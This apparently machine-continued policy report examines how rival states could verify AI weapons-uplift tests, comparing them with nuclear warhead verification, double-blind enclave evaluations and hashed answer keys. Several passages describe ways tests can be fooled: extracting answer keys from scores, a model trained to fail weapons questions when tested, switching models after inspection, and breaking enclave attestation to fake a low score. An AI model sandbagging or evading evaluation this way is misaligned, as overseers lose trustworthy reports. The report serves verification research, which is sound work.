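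Differencing the totals from before and after testers remove a question would do little harm if the rival did not know which question it was. The harm would be greater if the state had shown the rival that question as a sample before retiring it. The method is reliable only when both totals come from the same set of answers, because a model that retakes the test may answer other questions differently.

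A rival could learn much more if it were allowed to submit its own model for testing. Whitehill (2017), in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, describes an attack on a contest to classify medical images. Up to five times a day, contestants could submit guesses for 512 images and receive one overall score per submission. Whitehill chose the guesses so that every possible combination of right answers for a small batch of images, usually six, produced a different score. Fewer than 100 scores revealed all 512 answers, and Whitehill ranked fourth out of 848 without building a classifier.

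That contest used a score that reflected how confident each guess was. A plain count of correct answers reveals less each time, but an attacker could still change one answer at a time and see whether the total rose. A state that agreed to test a rival's model on secret questions could therefore reveal its answer key even if it reported only total scores.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest way to prevent differencing is to keep the test fixed. But a fixed test becomes less informative as models improve, and developers have more time to train for it, deliberately or not. The state could instead replace the whole test at once, in line with Whitehill's advice to judge contestants only on questions for which they have never received a score. New questions are expensive, however, and the rival could not easily compare the new total with the old one.

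If testers round the total to the nearest ten questions, removing a correctly answered question changes the reported figure only about one time in ten. When the figure does change, the rival still learns that the model answered that question correctly. Rounding can hide real improvement, since 96 and 104 would both become 100, but it loses little information because the margin of error on a 200-question test is already about 14 questions when a model gets half of them right.

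Testers can also add random noise to the total using differential privacy, a method that limits what the rival can learn about any one question. If two sets of results differ only on that question, the probability of any particular report must not differ between them by more than a factor of *e*^ε, where a smaller ε gives more protection. NIST considers the method relatively mature, and the US Census Bureau and large technology companies use it.

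With ε at 0.5, the factor is about 1.65. If a rival thought there was a 50% chance that the model had answered a certain question correctly, one report could raise that estimate to at most 62%. The usual kind of noise would keep the reported total within six questions of the true one 95% of the time. But protection weakens with each report, and after ten reports with fresh noise, the limit is more than 99%. If all ten covered the same results, the rival could also average them to remove much of the noise.

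Rounding and noise both distort low scores the most, and those are the scores that matter for an agreement. A model that answers four dangerous questions is very different from one that answers none, yet rounding to the nearest ten would report both as zero. With noise, a state caught underreporting could also blame chance.

The last remedy is to limit the number of totals a rival can request. Dwork, Smith and colleagues explain in *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data* that an attacker who obtains about as many totals as there are secret yes-or-no records can reconstruct nearly all of the records if the totals are too accurate. As a rough guide, errors well below the square root of the number of records are too small. For a 200-question test, the square root is about 14, so noise of several questions would not protect the results from a rival that could request 200 totals on subsets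 of its choice. Releasing one total and ten domain scores a year would be far less risky.

Limiting which totals the rival can request prevents it from following up on a suspicious figure. If the state decides case by case which requests to refuse, its refusals may also reveal information, so the two sides would do better to agree on the list of totals in advance.

### What a rival can conclude from a total

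Suppose a state reports that its model gave no dangerous help in 60 independent trials. If the model's true rate of giving such help were 5%, the chance of seeing none in 60 trials would be 0.95⁶⁰, or just under 5%. The result therefore rules out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about 5%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives surgeons a simple version of this calculation. When a complication has not occurred in *n* operations, its highest plausible rate is about 3/*n*.

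A 5% success rate is not reassuring, because someone who made 20 independent attempts would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Testers would need about 300 trials without a success to rule out rates above 1%, and about 3,000 to rule out rates above 0.1%. The trials must also be independent. Asking six questions ten times each provides much less evidence than asking 60 different questions.

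Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a clean result should change someone's mind. One of Kaur's examples is a test of 520 prompts that produces no harmful answers. Imagine that a rival thinks the model is equally likely to be dangerous or acceptable, and that a dangerous model gives harmful answers twice as often as an acceptable one:

| Harmful answers from a dangerous model | Harmful answers from an acceptable model | Chance that the model is dangerous after a clean result |
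|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 7% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 44% |

The same clean result is strong evidence in the first case and almost no evidence in the second. Any benchmark of practical size would be too small to detect very rare harms. If a dangerous model gave harmful answers in fewer than about 14 of every million trials, even 100,000 clean trials would not halve the odds that the model was dangerous.

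More encouragingly, Kaur points out that a test can be small if it separates dangerous models from acceptable ones. Suppose a red team would break 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails to break a model, the chance that the model is dangerous falls from 50% to 10%. That one attempt provides as much evidence as about 4,400 prompts in the second row of the table. But if the red team would break 90% of both kinds, a failure would leave the chance at 50%. These rates are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for real weapons tests.

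A rival therefore needs to know how likely the test was to expose a dangerous model, which it cannot tell from a total score. That likelihood depends partly on how hard the questions were. A score of zero would be good evidence that a model lacks an ability if most biology students could answer the questions, but not if the questions were too hard for most experts, because the model might still help a beginner with simpler problems.

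The question format can also affect whether aggregate scores show an improvement. OpenAI's o1 and its successor o3 both scored 59% on a version of the Virology Capabilities Test that asks for a single correct answer. On a harder version that asks for all the correct answers, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. A state that reported only the single-answer totals would have hidden this improvement, even though its figures were accurate.

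### What must accompany a total

STREAM's criteria give a good idea of what a rival would need. The table adapts them to an exchange between states.

| Information | Why the rival needs it | What it discloses |
|---|---|---|
| Number of questions and attempts | To calculate the margin of error | Very little |
| Question format and scoring method | To tell whether the total could hide progress | Very little |
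| Ability and type of attacker in question | To judge whether the test is relevant | A danger that the state takes seriously |
| Scores of beginners, experts and a public model | To judge how hard the questions were | How the state's model compares with people and other models |
| Model version and active safeguards | To know whether the state tested its most capable model | Possibly the existence of an unreleased model |
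| Elicitation effort | To judge whether the testers tried hard enough | Little if it covers only hours and computing limits, much more if it covers techniques |
| Thresholds set before the test | To stop the state from reinterpreting a bad result | How much risk the state will accept |
| Redacted example question | To check the difficulty and relevance | Some weapons knowledge, depending on the redaction |

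Running the secret test on an open-weight model, which anyone can download, could be especially useful because the rival could test the same model in its own way and see whether the two results were consistent. A surprisingly low score would suggest that the secret test was weak. This check would not catch a state that tested the public model thoroughly but its own model half-heartedly.

Thresholds would be easy to share but politically awkward. McCaslin and colleagues recommend registering them with a credible third party before testing begins. Rival states could send theirs directly to each other. A state whose results later exceeded its threshold would already have agreed that such a result was a problem. This makes the commitment more credible, but it also makes governments less likely to agree to it.

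Most of the table would fit in the Frontier Model Forum's first tier, but the details a suspicious rival would want most, such as how the testers elicited the model's abilities, belong in the second. A convincing aggregate report therefore has to disclose considerably more than the aggregate result. Even a complete report would not prove that the state had reported the true total, because proving that would require technical checks on the test itself.

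### Bad news and silence

A pass/fail verdict is safest to share when the model passes. If a state reports a fail, meaning that its model gives serious help with a weapon, the verdict alone can create an attention hazard, because anyone who learns of it knows that such help is possible and which model to try or steal. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that when a model crosses a danger threshold, researchers may choose to publish little more than the overall risk level, but even that might attract an attacker.

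*Trump-Xi Summit*, a September 2026 commentary from the American nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, suggests that the risk of AI-assisted biological weapons may depend more on what people believe AI can do than on what it can do. Even a mistaken verdict that a model helps with such weapons could persuade a terrorist group to try building one, or a rival government to start a weapons program. For a released American model, a private warning to China would add little to this hazard, since developers already publish such verdicts. The hazard is greater for an unreleased model that outsiders do not know about.

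States would therefore be tempted to report passes and say nothing about failures. This would not stay secret for long. If a state always reported a pass and never reported a failure, its rival could treat every missing report as a failure. In practice, some passes would also go unreported because of delays or ordinary secrecy. Suppose that 10% of models fail:

| Share of passes that go unreported | Chance that a missing report means a failure |
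|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 5% | 69% |
| 30% | 27% |
| 100% | 10% |

The last row, where the state never reports, is the only one in which the rival learns nothing from silence. When a state shares good news more reliably, the rival can infer more from its silence.

When there are several risk levels, states with worse results also come under pressure to report. If every state with a "low" result reports it, silence suggests "medium" or worse. A state with a "medium" result would then rather report it than let its rival assume "high". Eventually only states with the worst results would have a reason to stay silent, a process economists call unraveling. It depends on the rival knowing that a test took place and trusting the reports, and neither is certain for unreleased models.

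A publication halt that covers all results, good and bad, is harder to interpret than a single missing report. After the reported American halt in June 2026, a Chinese official could reasonably wonder whether Washington was hiding alarming results about American models or merely protecting commercial secrets.

The two states could instead agree to report on every new frontier model by a fixed date, whatever the result. Silence before that date would then not suggest a bad result, but each state would have to disclose bad results or break the agreement. To disclose less, a state could report only that either the model gives no uplift above an agreed limit or the state has restricted access to it. This would suit an agreement that let states keep dangerous models if they restricted access to them. The rival would not know which of the two was true, at least until it saw whether the model went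 on sale.

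## Information barriers in nuclear warhead verification

When a state reports only aggregate test results, its rival must trust it to add them up honestly. Nuclear arms controllers have spent decades developing equipment that reduces the need for this kind of trust. This equipment, called an information barrier, measures a secret object and releases only an agreed, non-secret answer.

When a state promises to dismantle some of its warheads and presents them in sealed containers, its rival needs to know that they are real, because the state could dismantle fakes and keep the real ones. But examining a warhead closely enough to be sure would reveal its design. The United States ran tests to study this problem in the 1960s, in a program called Cloudgap. A 1969 report on the tests concluded that demonstrating the destruction of weapons in existing facilities would reveal design secrets "even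 at the lowest level of intrusion", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads*.

Arms treaties have mostly avoided the problem by limiting missiles, bombers and launchers, which are fairly easy to observe, and counting warheads through the weapons that carry them (Perry, 2025, *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*). This approach leaves out warheads in storage and most short-range weapons. No known treaty has yet used an information barrier, or any of the other devices described below, to inspect warheads.

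### Attributes and templates

Equipment can check a warhead in two ways. In the attribute method, the two sides agree on a few non-secret properties a warhead should have, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, and the equipment reports whether the object has them. In the template method, the equipment records the object's detailed radiation signature and compares it with that of a reference warhead that the inspector already accepts as genuine.

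The attribute method is easier to cheat than the template method. If the agreed threshold is 2 kg of plutonium and a warhead contains 3.5 kg (invented figures), the owner could remove 1.4 kg and still pass. Glaser, Barak and Goldston point out in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that once the thresholds are set, the owner knows exactly which kinds of cheating will go unnoticed. In their computer simulations, a template comparison detected the removal of 800 grams. States have still preferred the attribute method, partly because the template method requires a secret object as the reference.

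### How an information barrier works

The United States, Russia and the IAEA designed the best-documented barrier during the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002. They wanted the IAEA to monitor plutonium from dismantled weapons without learning secrets. They also had a legal reason to protect those secrets, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty bans helping other states acquire nuclear weapons and IAEA inspectors come from many countries.

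Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001), in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*, describe the design, known as the AVNG:

1. An operator puts a sealed container into a shielded chamber and closes the door.
2. One detector measures gamma rays, whose energies show whether plutonium is present and in what mix of isotopes. Another counts neutrons, which helps to determine the mass.
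3. Simple computers analyze the measurements. They have no hard drives, and they keep secret data only in memory that goes blank when the power is off.
4. Another component compares the results with three agreed criteria: the container holds plutonium, the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1 (a sign of weapons-grade material), and the mass is above a threshold.
5. A one-way link carries the three yes-or-no answers to a panel outside, where each appears as a green or red light.

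The inspector receives at most three bits of information. A separate "security watchdog" cuts the power, erasing the data, if anyone breaks into the equipment during a secret measurement.

MacArthur, Langner and colleagues acknowledge in *The Attribute Measurement Technique* that three lights give an inspector little reason to believe the result. The AVNG therefore also has an open mode, in which inspectors can watch it measure non-secret plutonium and see all the data. The detectors and their computers receive no signal about which mode is in use, so it is harder for a dishonest designer to make them work properly only when inspectors can see the data.

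### The demonstration in Sarov

Russian scientists built an AVNG at Sarov, a closed nuclear weapons center, and demonstrated it to American observers in June 2009. Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, in *AVNG System Demonstration*, report that it gave the correct lights for every item measured. With the mass threshold set at 2 kg, the correct lights for three of the plutonium samples were:

| Sample | Plutonium present | Isotope ratio below 0.1 | More than 2 kg |
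|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 kg, ratio 0.07 | Green | Green | Green |
| 1 kg, ratio 0.07 | Green | Green | Red |
| 1 kg, ratio 0.25 | Green | Red | Red |

The operators also measured a decoy that emitted neutrons and gamma rays but contained no plutonium. When they opened a door during a simulated secret measurement, the system shut itself down.

The Americans followed the work from a conference room in an unrestricted area, by telephone and by watching a video each afternoon. To check that the video was genuine, they gave the Russians an unpredictable object each morning, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for it on the screen. They also asked the operators by telephone to wave at the camera at particular moments.

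All the plutonium used at Sarov was unclassified. American scientists had already used their own information barrier to measure a classified plutonium item in front of a Russian delegation, according to *Results of Gamma-Ray Measurements from a Recent Demonstration for Russian Technical Experts*.

The Trilateral Initiative ended seven years before the Sarov demonstration. In 2002, new governments in Washington and Moscow declared it a success and left each state to negotiate an agreement with the IAEA. Those negotiations never took place, according to *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014), a report from the Vienna research center VCDNP. Mayhew (2021), in *Verification Is Possible*, mainly blames a loss of political will. The three parties had also not settled the costs, which one unofficial estimate put at $10 million a year, or how to be sure the equipment's readings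 were genuine. Mayhew thinks they could probably have solved these problems with more time.

Secrecy also made the equipment harder to repair. Langner and colleagues recall that two American prototypes had intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode, when the scientists could not see any diagnostic information. They suggested letting the owner read error codes through a one-way link.

### The British and Norwegian device

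In 2007, Britain and Norway began the first collaboration on warhead verification research between a state with nuclear weapons and a state without them. They built a portable, battery-powered information barrier that checks only whether plutonium is weapons-grade.

Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) describes how scientists tested an information barrier on plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, changed it to improve its accuracy, and tested it again in 2014 on internationally recognized samples. They wrote the software in both a high-level programming language and one close to machine code to find out which version would be easier to check for tampering. The two governments call the device a research tool and expect it would be difficult to use in real inspections.

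In a 2010 exercise at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, Norwegians played inspectors from the fictional state of Luvania. Because their British hosts would not explain how the warhead containers were made, the inspectors could not judge whether their seals and radiation detector would work, and they worried that the hosts could fake a measurement. Even a perfect information barrier would not have given them the information they needed about the containers and the building. Britain and Norway concluded that the two sides should agree on detailed procedures and exchange a lot of background information well before any inspection.

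### Who supplies the equipment

The owner of a warhead must check that the measuring equipment will not leak secrets, which specialists call "certification", and the inspector must check that it will not produce false results, which they call "authentication". Each side would like to supply the equipment and to be the last to handle it before the measurement, but only one can.

In *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, Philippe, Barak and Glaser observe that most projects end up assuming the owner will supply the equipment. This makes certification fairly easy but authentication extremely difficult. The owner might have hidden a switch in the hardware or software that turns the light green, and the inspector cannot take the equipment apart afterwards because it has processed secret data.

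Designing the equipment together helps, because both sides then know how it should work. Each can also build its own copy and compare the two. But MacArthur and colleagues caution that joint design solves only part of the problem, and that it becomes harder with each additional country.

Philippe and colleagues suggest that the inspector could instead supply a single-use barrier. The owner would run the inspection in the inspector's presence and commit to the result without revealing it. The owner would then keep the device, which they could examine or even destroy, and release the result only once satisfied that the device tested only for what was agreed. The main danger is that the inspector might have secretly built it to test for something else, so that a green light could mean, for example, that the warhead was of a particular type.

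### A method that never records the secret

Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed avoiding the equipment problem with a zero-knowledge protocol, which applies the idea of a zero-knowledge proof to physical objects. In their example, Alice wants to prove to Bob that two bags contain the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She secretly puts equal numbers of marbles into two buckets, then empties one bag into each. If the buckets still hold equal numbers, the bags did too. Bob can count the marbles in the buckets, but he cannot tell how many came from the bags. To prevent cheating, Alice prepares ten pairs of buckets, and Bob inspects nine pairs of his choice before she uses the tenth.

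*Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2013) describes a version that uses bubbles instead of marbles. A neutron beam passes through the object and strikes an array of detectors that contain no electronics. Each detector holds tiny droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. The pattern of bubbles would normally form an image of the object's interior, so the owner adds bubbles to each detector beforehand to hide the image.

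If a genuine warhead would produce 600 bubbles in the detector at one position, the owner secretly preloads that detector with 400, so it contains about 1,000 after the measurement. At a position where the warhead would produce 250, the owner preloads 750. Every detector ends up with about 1,000 bubbles, a number the inspector knew in advance.

Neutron counts vary randomly, typically by about the square root of the total, so a total of 1,000 should vary by about 32. The preload has to vary in the same way. If it were always exactly 400, the total would vary only by the square root of the remaining 600, or about 24. After enough measurements, the inspector could calculate the secret 600 from that variation.

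Now suppose that the owner submits a fake that produces 700 bubbles where a real warhead produces 600. To hide the difference, the owner could preload 300 bubbles for the fake and 400 for the reference warhead. But the inspector chooses which detector goes with which object:

| Inspector's choice | Reference warhead | Fake |
|---|---|---|
| As the owner hoped | 600 + 400 = 1,000 | 700 + 300 = 1,000 |
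| Swapped | 600 + 300 = 900 | 700 + 400 = 1,100 |

After a swap, both totals differ from 1,000 by about three times the normal variation. An inspection would use many detectors at once. The owner has a 50% chance of escaping detection in one round, but only about a 3% chance over five rounds. Checking many warheads together is more efficient. Philippe and colleagues calculate that an owner who hid one fake among 25 warheads, alongside a genuine reference, would have a 96% chance of being caught in a single round. The fake would escape only if the inspector gave it the one set of detectors, out of 26, that the owner had prepared for it.

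Cheating also exposes information the owner wants to protect, because when the totals do not come to 1,000, the leftover pattern reveals something about the owner's secret preloads. Glaser told Davinroy, in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, that this gives the owner a reason to be honest.

### Simulations and experiments

Glaser and colleagues simulated an inspection of the British Test Object, a set of nested shells that contains no nuclear material. To simulate a fake, they replaced its tungsten rings with lead ones of the same size. Measurements from 60 to 65 detectors were enough to catch the fake more than 99% of the time. The test would also wrongly flag 5% of genuine objects, which inspectors would then test again.

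High-energy neutrons distinguish some isotopes poorly, however, so a fake made of the wrong grade of material might pass. Glaser and Goldston (2015) therefore also simulated a lower-energy beam in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, using one sphere of weapons-grade plutonium and one of a less pure grade.

The Princeton group later built a grid of bubble detectors and used it in the first experimental demonstration of the protocol. Glaser explained in Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* that one question for the experiments was whether anyone could tell a preloaded bubble from a fresh one. If so, an inspector could count the preloaded bubbles and work out the secret.

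In 2016, Kemp and colleagues proposed another method, which hides secrets physically rather than electronically. It would check an object's shape and isotopes. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Kemp called it the first "unspoofable" system for verifying warheads.

### The review by Sandia National Laboratories

Specialists at Sandia, one of the American nuclear weapons laboratories, examined the Princeton protocol in September 2014 with a colleague from Los Alamos. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, in *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, particularly liked the inspector's last-minute choice, which they thought could be valuable with other equipment too. They also raised several objections:

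- **The reference.** The protocol shows only that objects are alike. If the inspector has no independent reason to trust the reference warhead, all the containers could be equally empty. Taking the reference from a deployed missile would help, but inspectors would then have to keep track of it from one inspection to the next.
- **Accidental leaks.** An honest owner can lose secrets through a mistake. If the object is slightly out of place, its edges may show up in the bubble counts. If the neutron source fails to switch on, the detectors contain only the preload, which reveals the whole secret image in reverse.
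- **Proof that the test can fail.** Inspectors would want to see the system reject a fake, but a rejection exposes part of the preload.
- **Cost.** A computer can repeat a cryptographic proof many times at little expense, while each warhead measurement could take hours.

Marleau and colleagues suggested mixing up the detectors before anyone counts the bubbles, so that the inspector could see that some totals were wrong but not where. Glaser and Goldston proposed that both sides photograph the detectors, leave the film undeveloped, and then let the owner check the results privately before the inspector does. The inspector could later compare the detectors with the photographs to make sure the owner had not altered them. However, Marleau and colleagues warned that if the owner can withhold a result, the inspector's choice gives less protection against cheating.

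### How AI tests compare

Glaser, Barak and Goldston thought their idea might have uses beyond disarmament. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014) suggests comparing confidential data without ever measuring them. An AI weapons-uplift test has a counterpart for most parts of a warhead inspection, but the match is often poor:

| Warhead inspection | AI test | Main difference |
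|---|---|---|
| Warhead in a sealed container | Model on a secure server | The owner can copy or alter a model |
| Radiation detector | Questions, tasks and elicitation | These are secret too |
| Plutonium thresholds | Highest acceptable score or uplift | The number depends on how testers measure it |
| Certified plutonium sample | Open-weight model used to check the test | Nobody can certify how much uplift it gives |
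| Reference warhead | Model that both states accept as harmless | None exists |
| Red and green lights | Pass/fail verdict | A broken test can produce a pass |
| Inspector's choice of detector | Rival's choice of server to test | The owner may be able to switch models afterwards |

Unlike a state that dismantles a genuine warhead, a state that submits a genuine model for testing still has it afterward, and can keep a more dangerous version elsewhere. Nuclear inspectors also face the problem of hidden warheads, but Glaser and Goldston treat finding them as a separate task that their protocol does not address. Hidden models are easier to produce because copying a model takes only storage space, while a warhead requires plutonium or enriched uranium, which is hard to make. The owner can also change what a model can do after the test by training it further or giving it new tools.

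Plutonium emits gamma rays at fixed energies that its owner cannot change. A model's answers, however, depend on the prompt, the tools and the training, and a developer could train a model to get weapons questions wrong. The AVNG's designers dealt with a similar danger in their equipment by keeping the detectors from receiving any signal about which mode the system was in. Testers could likewise try to avoid giving a model any sign that it was being tested, but a long series of questions about weapons would be hard to disguise.

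An AI test also has to protect two secrets, the model and the test questions. Inspectors can know everything about a radiation detector, and states need that openness to design one jointly. The questions in an AI test serve the same purpose as the detector, but they may be as sensitive as the model. Computing methods that hide both the questions and the model's weights might help, though each state would still have to trust the computers.

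Unlike "more than 2 kg of plutonium", "less than 10% uplift" does not mean the same thing in the United States and China, because measured uplift depends on the comparison group, as the novice trial by Zhang and colleagues showed. The two states could agree on a maximum score on a fixed test, which an information barrier could easily check, but they might still disagree about whether a model below that score was safe.

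A more basic problem with the template method is that it shows only that two items match. If two models each answer 120 of 200 dangerous questions correctly and their owner secretly adds 80 to both scores, both totals are 200. The rival learns that the models performed equally well, but not what they scored. Both could be dangerous, just as all of Sandia's containers could be empty. An inspector can reasonably trust that a warhead from a deployed missile is real, because a state has little reason to rely on fakes for its defense. A widely used AI model is just as certain to be genuine, but it could still be dangerous.

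Templates are more useful for showing that a model is the same one testers examined earlier. A digital fingerprint computed from the weights can confirm this exactly, without the random variation of neutron counts. However, any update to the weights changes the fingerprint, even if the update is harmless. Giving the model a new tool can also make it more dangerous without changing the fingerprint.

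A broken AVNG detector finds no plutonium, so the warhead fails inspection. But if an AI test breaks, or someone leaves the safeguards on, the model scores poorly and therefore passes. A rival that saw only a green light could not tell this from a valid pass. Testers could include difficult but harmless questions that the model must answer correctly for a pass to count, much as AVNG operators began each day by measuring a known radioactive source. This would catch a broken test, but not a model trained to fail only on weapons questions.

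The inspector's last-minute choice may be the easiest part to adapt. Suppose a state says all its servers run the same approved model, but one in ten runs a dangerous version. A rival that tested 20 servers at random would have an 88% chance of including at least one running the dangerous version. This would work only if the state could not change the software after learning which servers the rival had chosen. Switching models can take minutes and is much easier than replacing a warhead in a sealed and guarded container.

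## Running secret tests on secret models

Unlike a warhead inspection, an AI weapons-uplift test must protect two secrets, the developer's model and the evaluator's questions. In a double-blind evaluation, neither side sees the other's secret. Both secrets go into a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that runs agreed code on data its operator cannot read.

### How a double-blind evaluation works

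The protection starts with the chip. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains that the manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, which uses them to sign messages. The manufacturer also publishes certificates, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. While the enclave is running, the chip encrypts everything in its memory with a temporary key, so a cloud provider that copied the memory would get only scrambled data.

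The chip can also issue an "attestation", a signed report with a digital fingerprint of all the software in the enclave. Ideally that software is public, so that anyone can rebuild it and check that the fingerprints match.

The evaluation has seven steps:

1. **Preparation.** The developer gathers the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator gathers the questions and the code that analyzes the answers.
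2. **Launch.** One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
3. **Attestation.** Both request an attestation and compare the fingerprint with the one they expect.
4. **Practice.** If their code has to fit together closely, they exchange fake versions of the model and the questions to develop it with.
5. **Upload.** Each sends its secrets to the enclave in encrypted form, along with its code.
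6. **Approval.** Each reviews and approves the other's code.
7. **Run.** The enclave runs the test, sends the result to the agreed recipients and shuts down.

Code is harder to approve when it contains trade secrets. Either side can hide parts of its code, and the software then confirms that those parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The other side does not learn what the hidden code calculates but has good reason to believe that the code cannot leak anything.

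### The August 2026 pilot

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first double-blind evaluations of a proprietary model (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was a small one from 2025 and ran on a single NVIDIA chip in Google's cloud.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) ran one test with prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark of the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had ever processed these prompts, which came from the benchmark's reserve set. They covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards, as well as cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran another test with its own private prompts, written to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

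The nonprofit OpenMined provided PySyft, the software that managed the uploads and approvals. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the model's responses.

Trask and colleagues report no scores, so the pilot is evidence that the procedure works, but not that the model is safe. They also describe several weaknesses. Google could not easily rebuild its software from open-source parts, so AVERI agreed to run some code it could not inspect. Outsiders could not reproduce the exact fingerprint of the enclave's operating system, because building it requires private signing keys. Google, which developed the model and hosted the computer, also used its own services to sign and check the attestation. A rival state would be unlikely to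 accept this arrangement.

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes an earlier trial in 2024 that used public material in place of secrets. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old open model, and the British AI institute supplied five rows from a public biology dataset. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes. The computers needed 71 seconds of that, and people spent the rest approving the code, even though they were all on the same call and had no secrets to protect.

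Enclaves can now hold much larger models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* noted that NVIDIA's enclave technology worked on only one chip at a time. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the Brussels think tank Pour Demain had run GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, in an enclave across eight chips. The enclave slowed the model by about 7% in ordinary use and by a third when evaluators recorded its internal activity.

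### Hashed answer keys

*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes a simpler method that needs no special hardware. The tester publishes the test's questions with an answer key scrambled by a hash function, which turns any text into a string of characters that nobody can feasibly turn back into the original. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns "hello" into a string that begins 2cf24dba and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3.

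Suppose experts publish the question "Which compound gives bananas their characteristic smell?" with the hash of "isoamyl acetate". A developer puts the question to its model, hashes the model's answer and compares the two hashes. If they match, the answer is right; otherwise, the developer still doesn't know the expected answer. "Banana oil", another name for the same compound, would fail, so each question needs one precise answer.

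An attacker cannot reverse a hash but can guess the answer that produced it. If the answer is "yes" or "no", the attacker hashes both words and sees which one matches. Bricman therefore recommends questions with obscure answers and a deliberately slow hash function, which would take an ordinary processor core about a minute per guess. Mixing the question into each hash also prevents attackers from reusing their work on other questions.

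These precautions might stop an individual, but a state with 100,000 cores could check ten million possible answers in 100 minutes. A language model could shorten the search by suggesting the most likely answers first. If the model gave the right answer once in a hundred attempts, an attacker with a single core would typically find it within a few hours.

Even a perfect hash has a serious flaw when shared with a rival state, because the rival can use it to confirm correct guesses. A weapons scientist choosing between two approaches could hash both and learn which one is marked correct in the test.

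The developer must also put the questions to its model, so they have to stay readable and can still create an attention hazard. Bricman suggests adding decoys, but warns that if only 10% of the questions matter, a model could score 90% without answering any of the ones that matter. The method suits a developer that wants to know what its model can do. It cannot convince a suspicious rival, because a hashed key does not stop the developer from lying about its model's score.

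### Proving that an answer is correct

In *P4Bench*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues publish a set of mathematical problems and keep the answers private. A developer cannot falsely claim a correct answer, because it must submit a zero-knowledge proof that its model's answer is correct. Anyone can check the proof without learning the answer.

One of the two kinds of problem they used is the discrete logarithm. A tiny example is to find the power of 3 that leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 17. The answer is 4, because 3⁴ is 81, which is 4 × 17 + 13. A developer could prove that it knows this answer as follows:

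1. The developer secretly picks a random number, say 6, and announces the remainder when 3⁶ is divided by 17, which is 15.
2. The checker tosses a coin. Heads means that the developer must reveal the random number, and tails that it must reveal the sum of the random number and the answer.
3. On heads, the developer sends 6, and the checker confirms that 3⁶ leaves 15. On tails, it sends 10, and the checker confirms that 3¹⁰ leaves the same remainder as 15 × 13. Both leave 8.

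The checker sees either 6 or 10 but never both, so the answer stays hidden. For complete secrecy, the sum has to start again from 0 after 15, like the hours on a clock. A developer that does not know the answer can prepare for heads or tails but not both, so it has a 50% chance of passing one round and less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20. The bubble-detector protocol for warheads catches cheats in much the same way. P4Bench uses a more advanced proof that fits into a single short message.

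This works only if a formula can check the answer, and no formula can check whether advice about a laboratory problem would work. The proof also does not show that the model found the answer, since a person or another program could have found it.

P4Bench lets a developer prove that its model succeeded, but a state that has promised in an arms agreement not to provide weapons uplift needs to prove that its model failed. The absence of a proof of success would not show that the model failed, because the state could withhold a correct answer.

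### Whether rival states could trust the chip

An enclave protects its users only if the chip's manufacturer and the computer's host do not conspire against them. AVERI could reasonably take that risk with NVIDIA, Intel and Google. China would have more reason to worry, because all three are American companies that Washington might be able to compel to help. Huawei has also worked on enclave technology, but American officials would have the same doubts about a Chinese chip. Running the test on one chip from each country would make a forged result easier to detect, but it would expose the test and the model to both manufacturers.

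A state that has the computer may be able to break its protections without the manufacturer's help. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that NVIDIA did not design its enclaves to resist advanced physical attacks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls the security record of such hardware mixed at best. Researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the protections of leading companies, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's enclaves and related technology in 2024. *Attestable Audits* (2025) mentions attacks that observe a chip's side effects, interfere with its operation or cause errors in how it locates data in memory.

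In October 2025, academic researchers announced TEE.fail, an attack in which a device costing less than $1,000 read the traffic between a processor and its memory. They used it to extract signing keys from Intel's enclave technology, the kind that later protected the host computer in Google's pilot. Someone with such a key could run an ordinary, unprotected computer and issue attestations that looked genuine. This would let a model's owner read the questions and fake a low score, or let an evaluator steal the weights.

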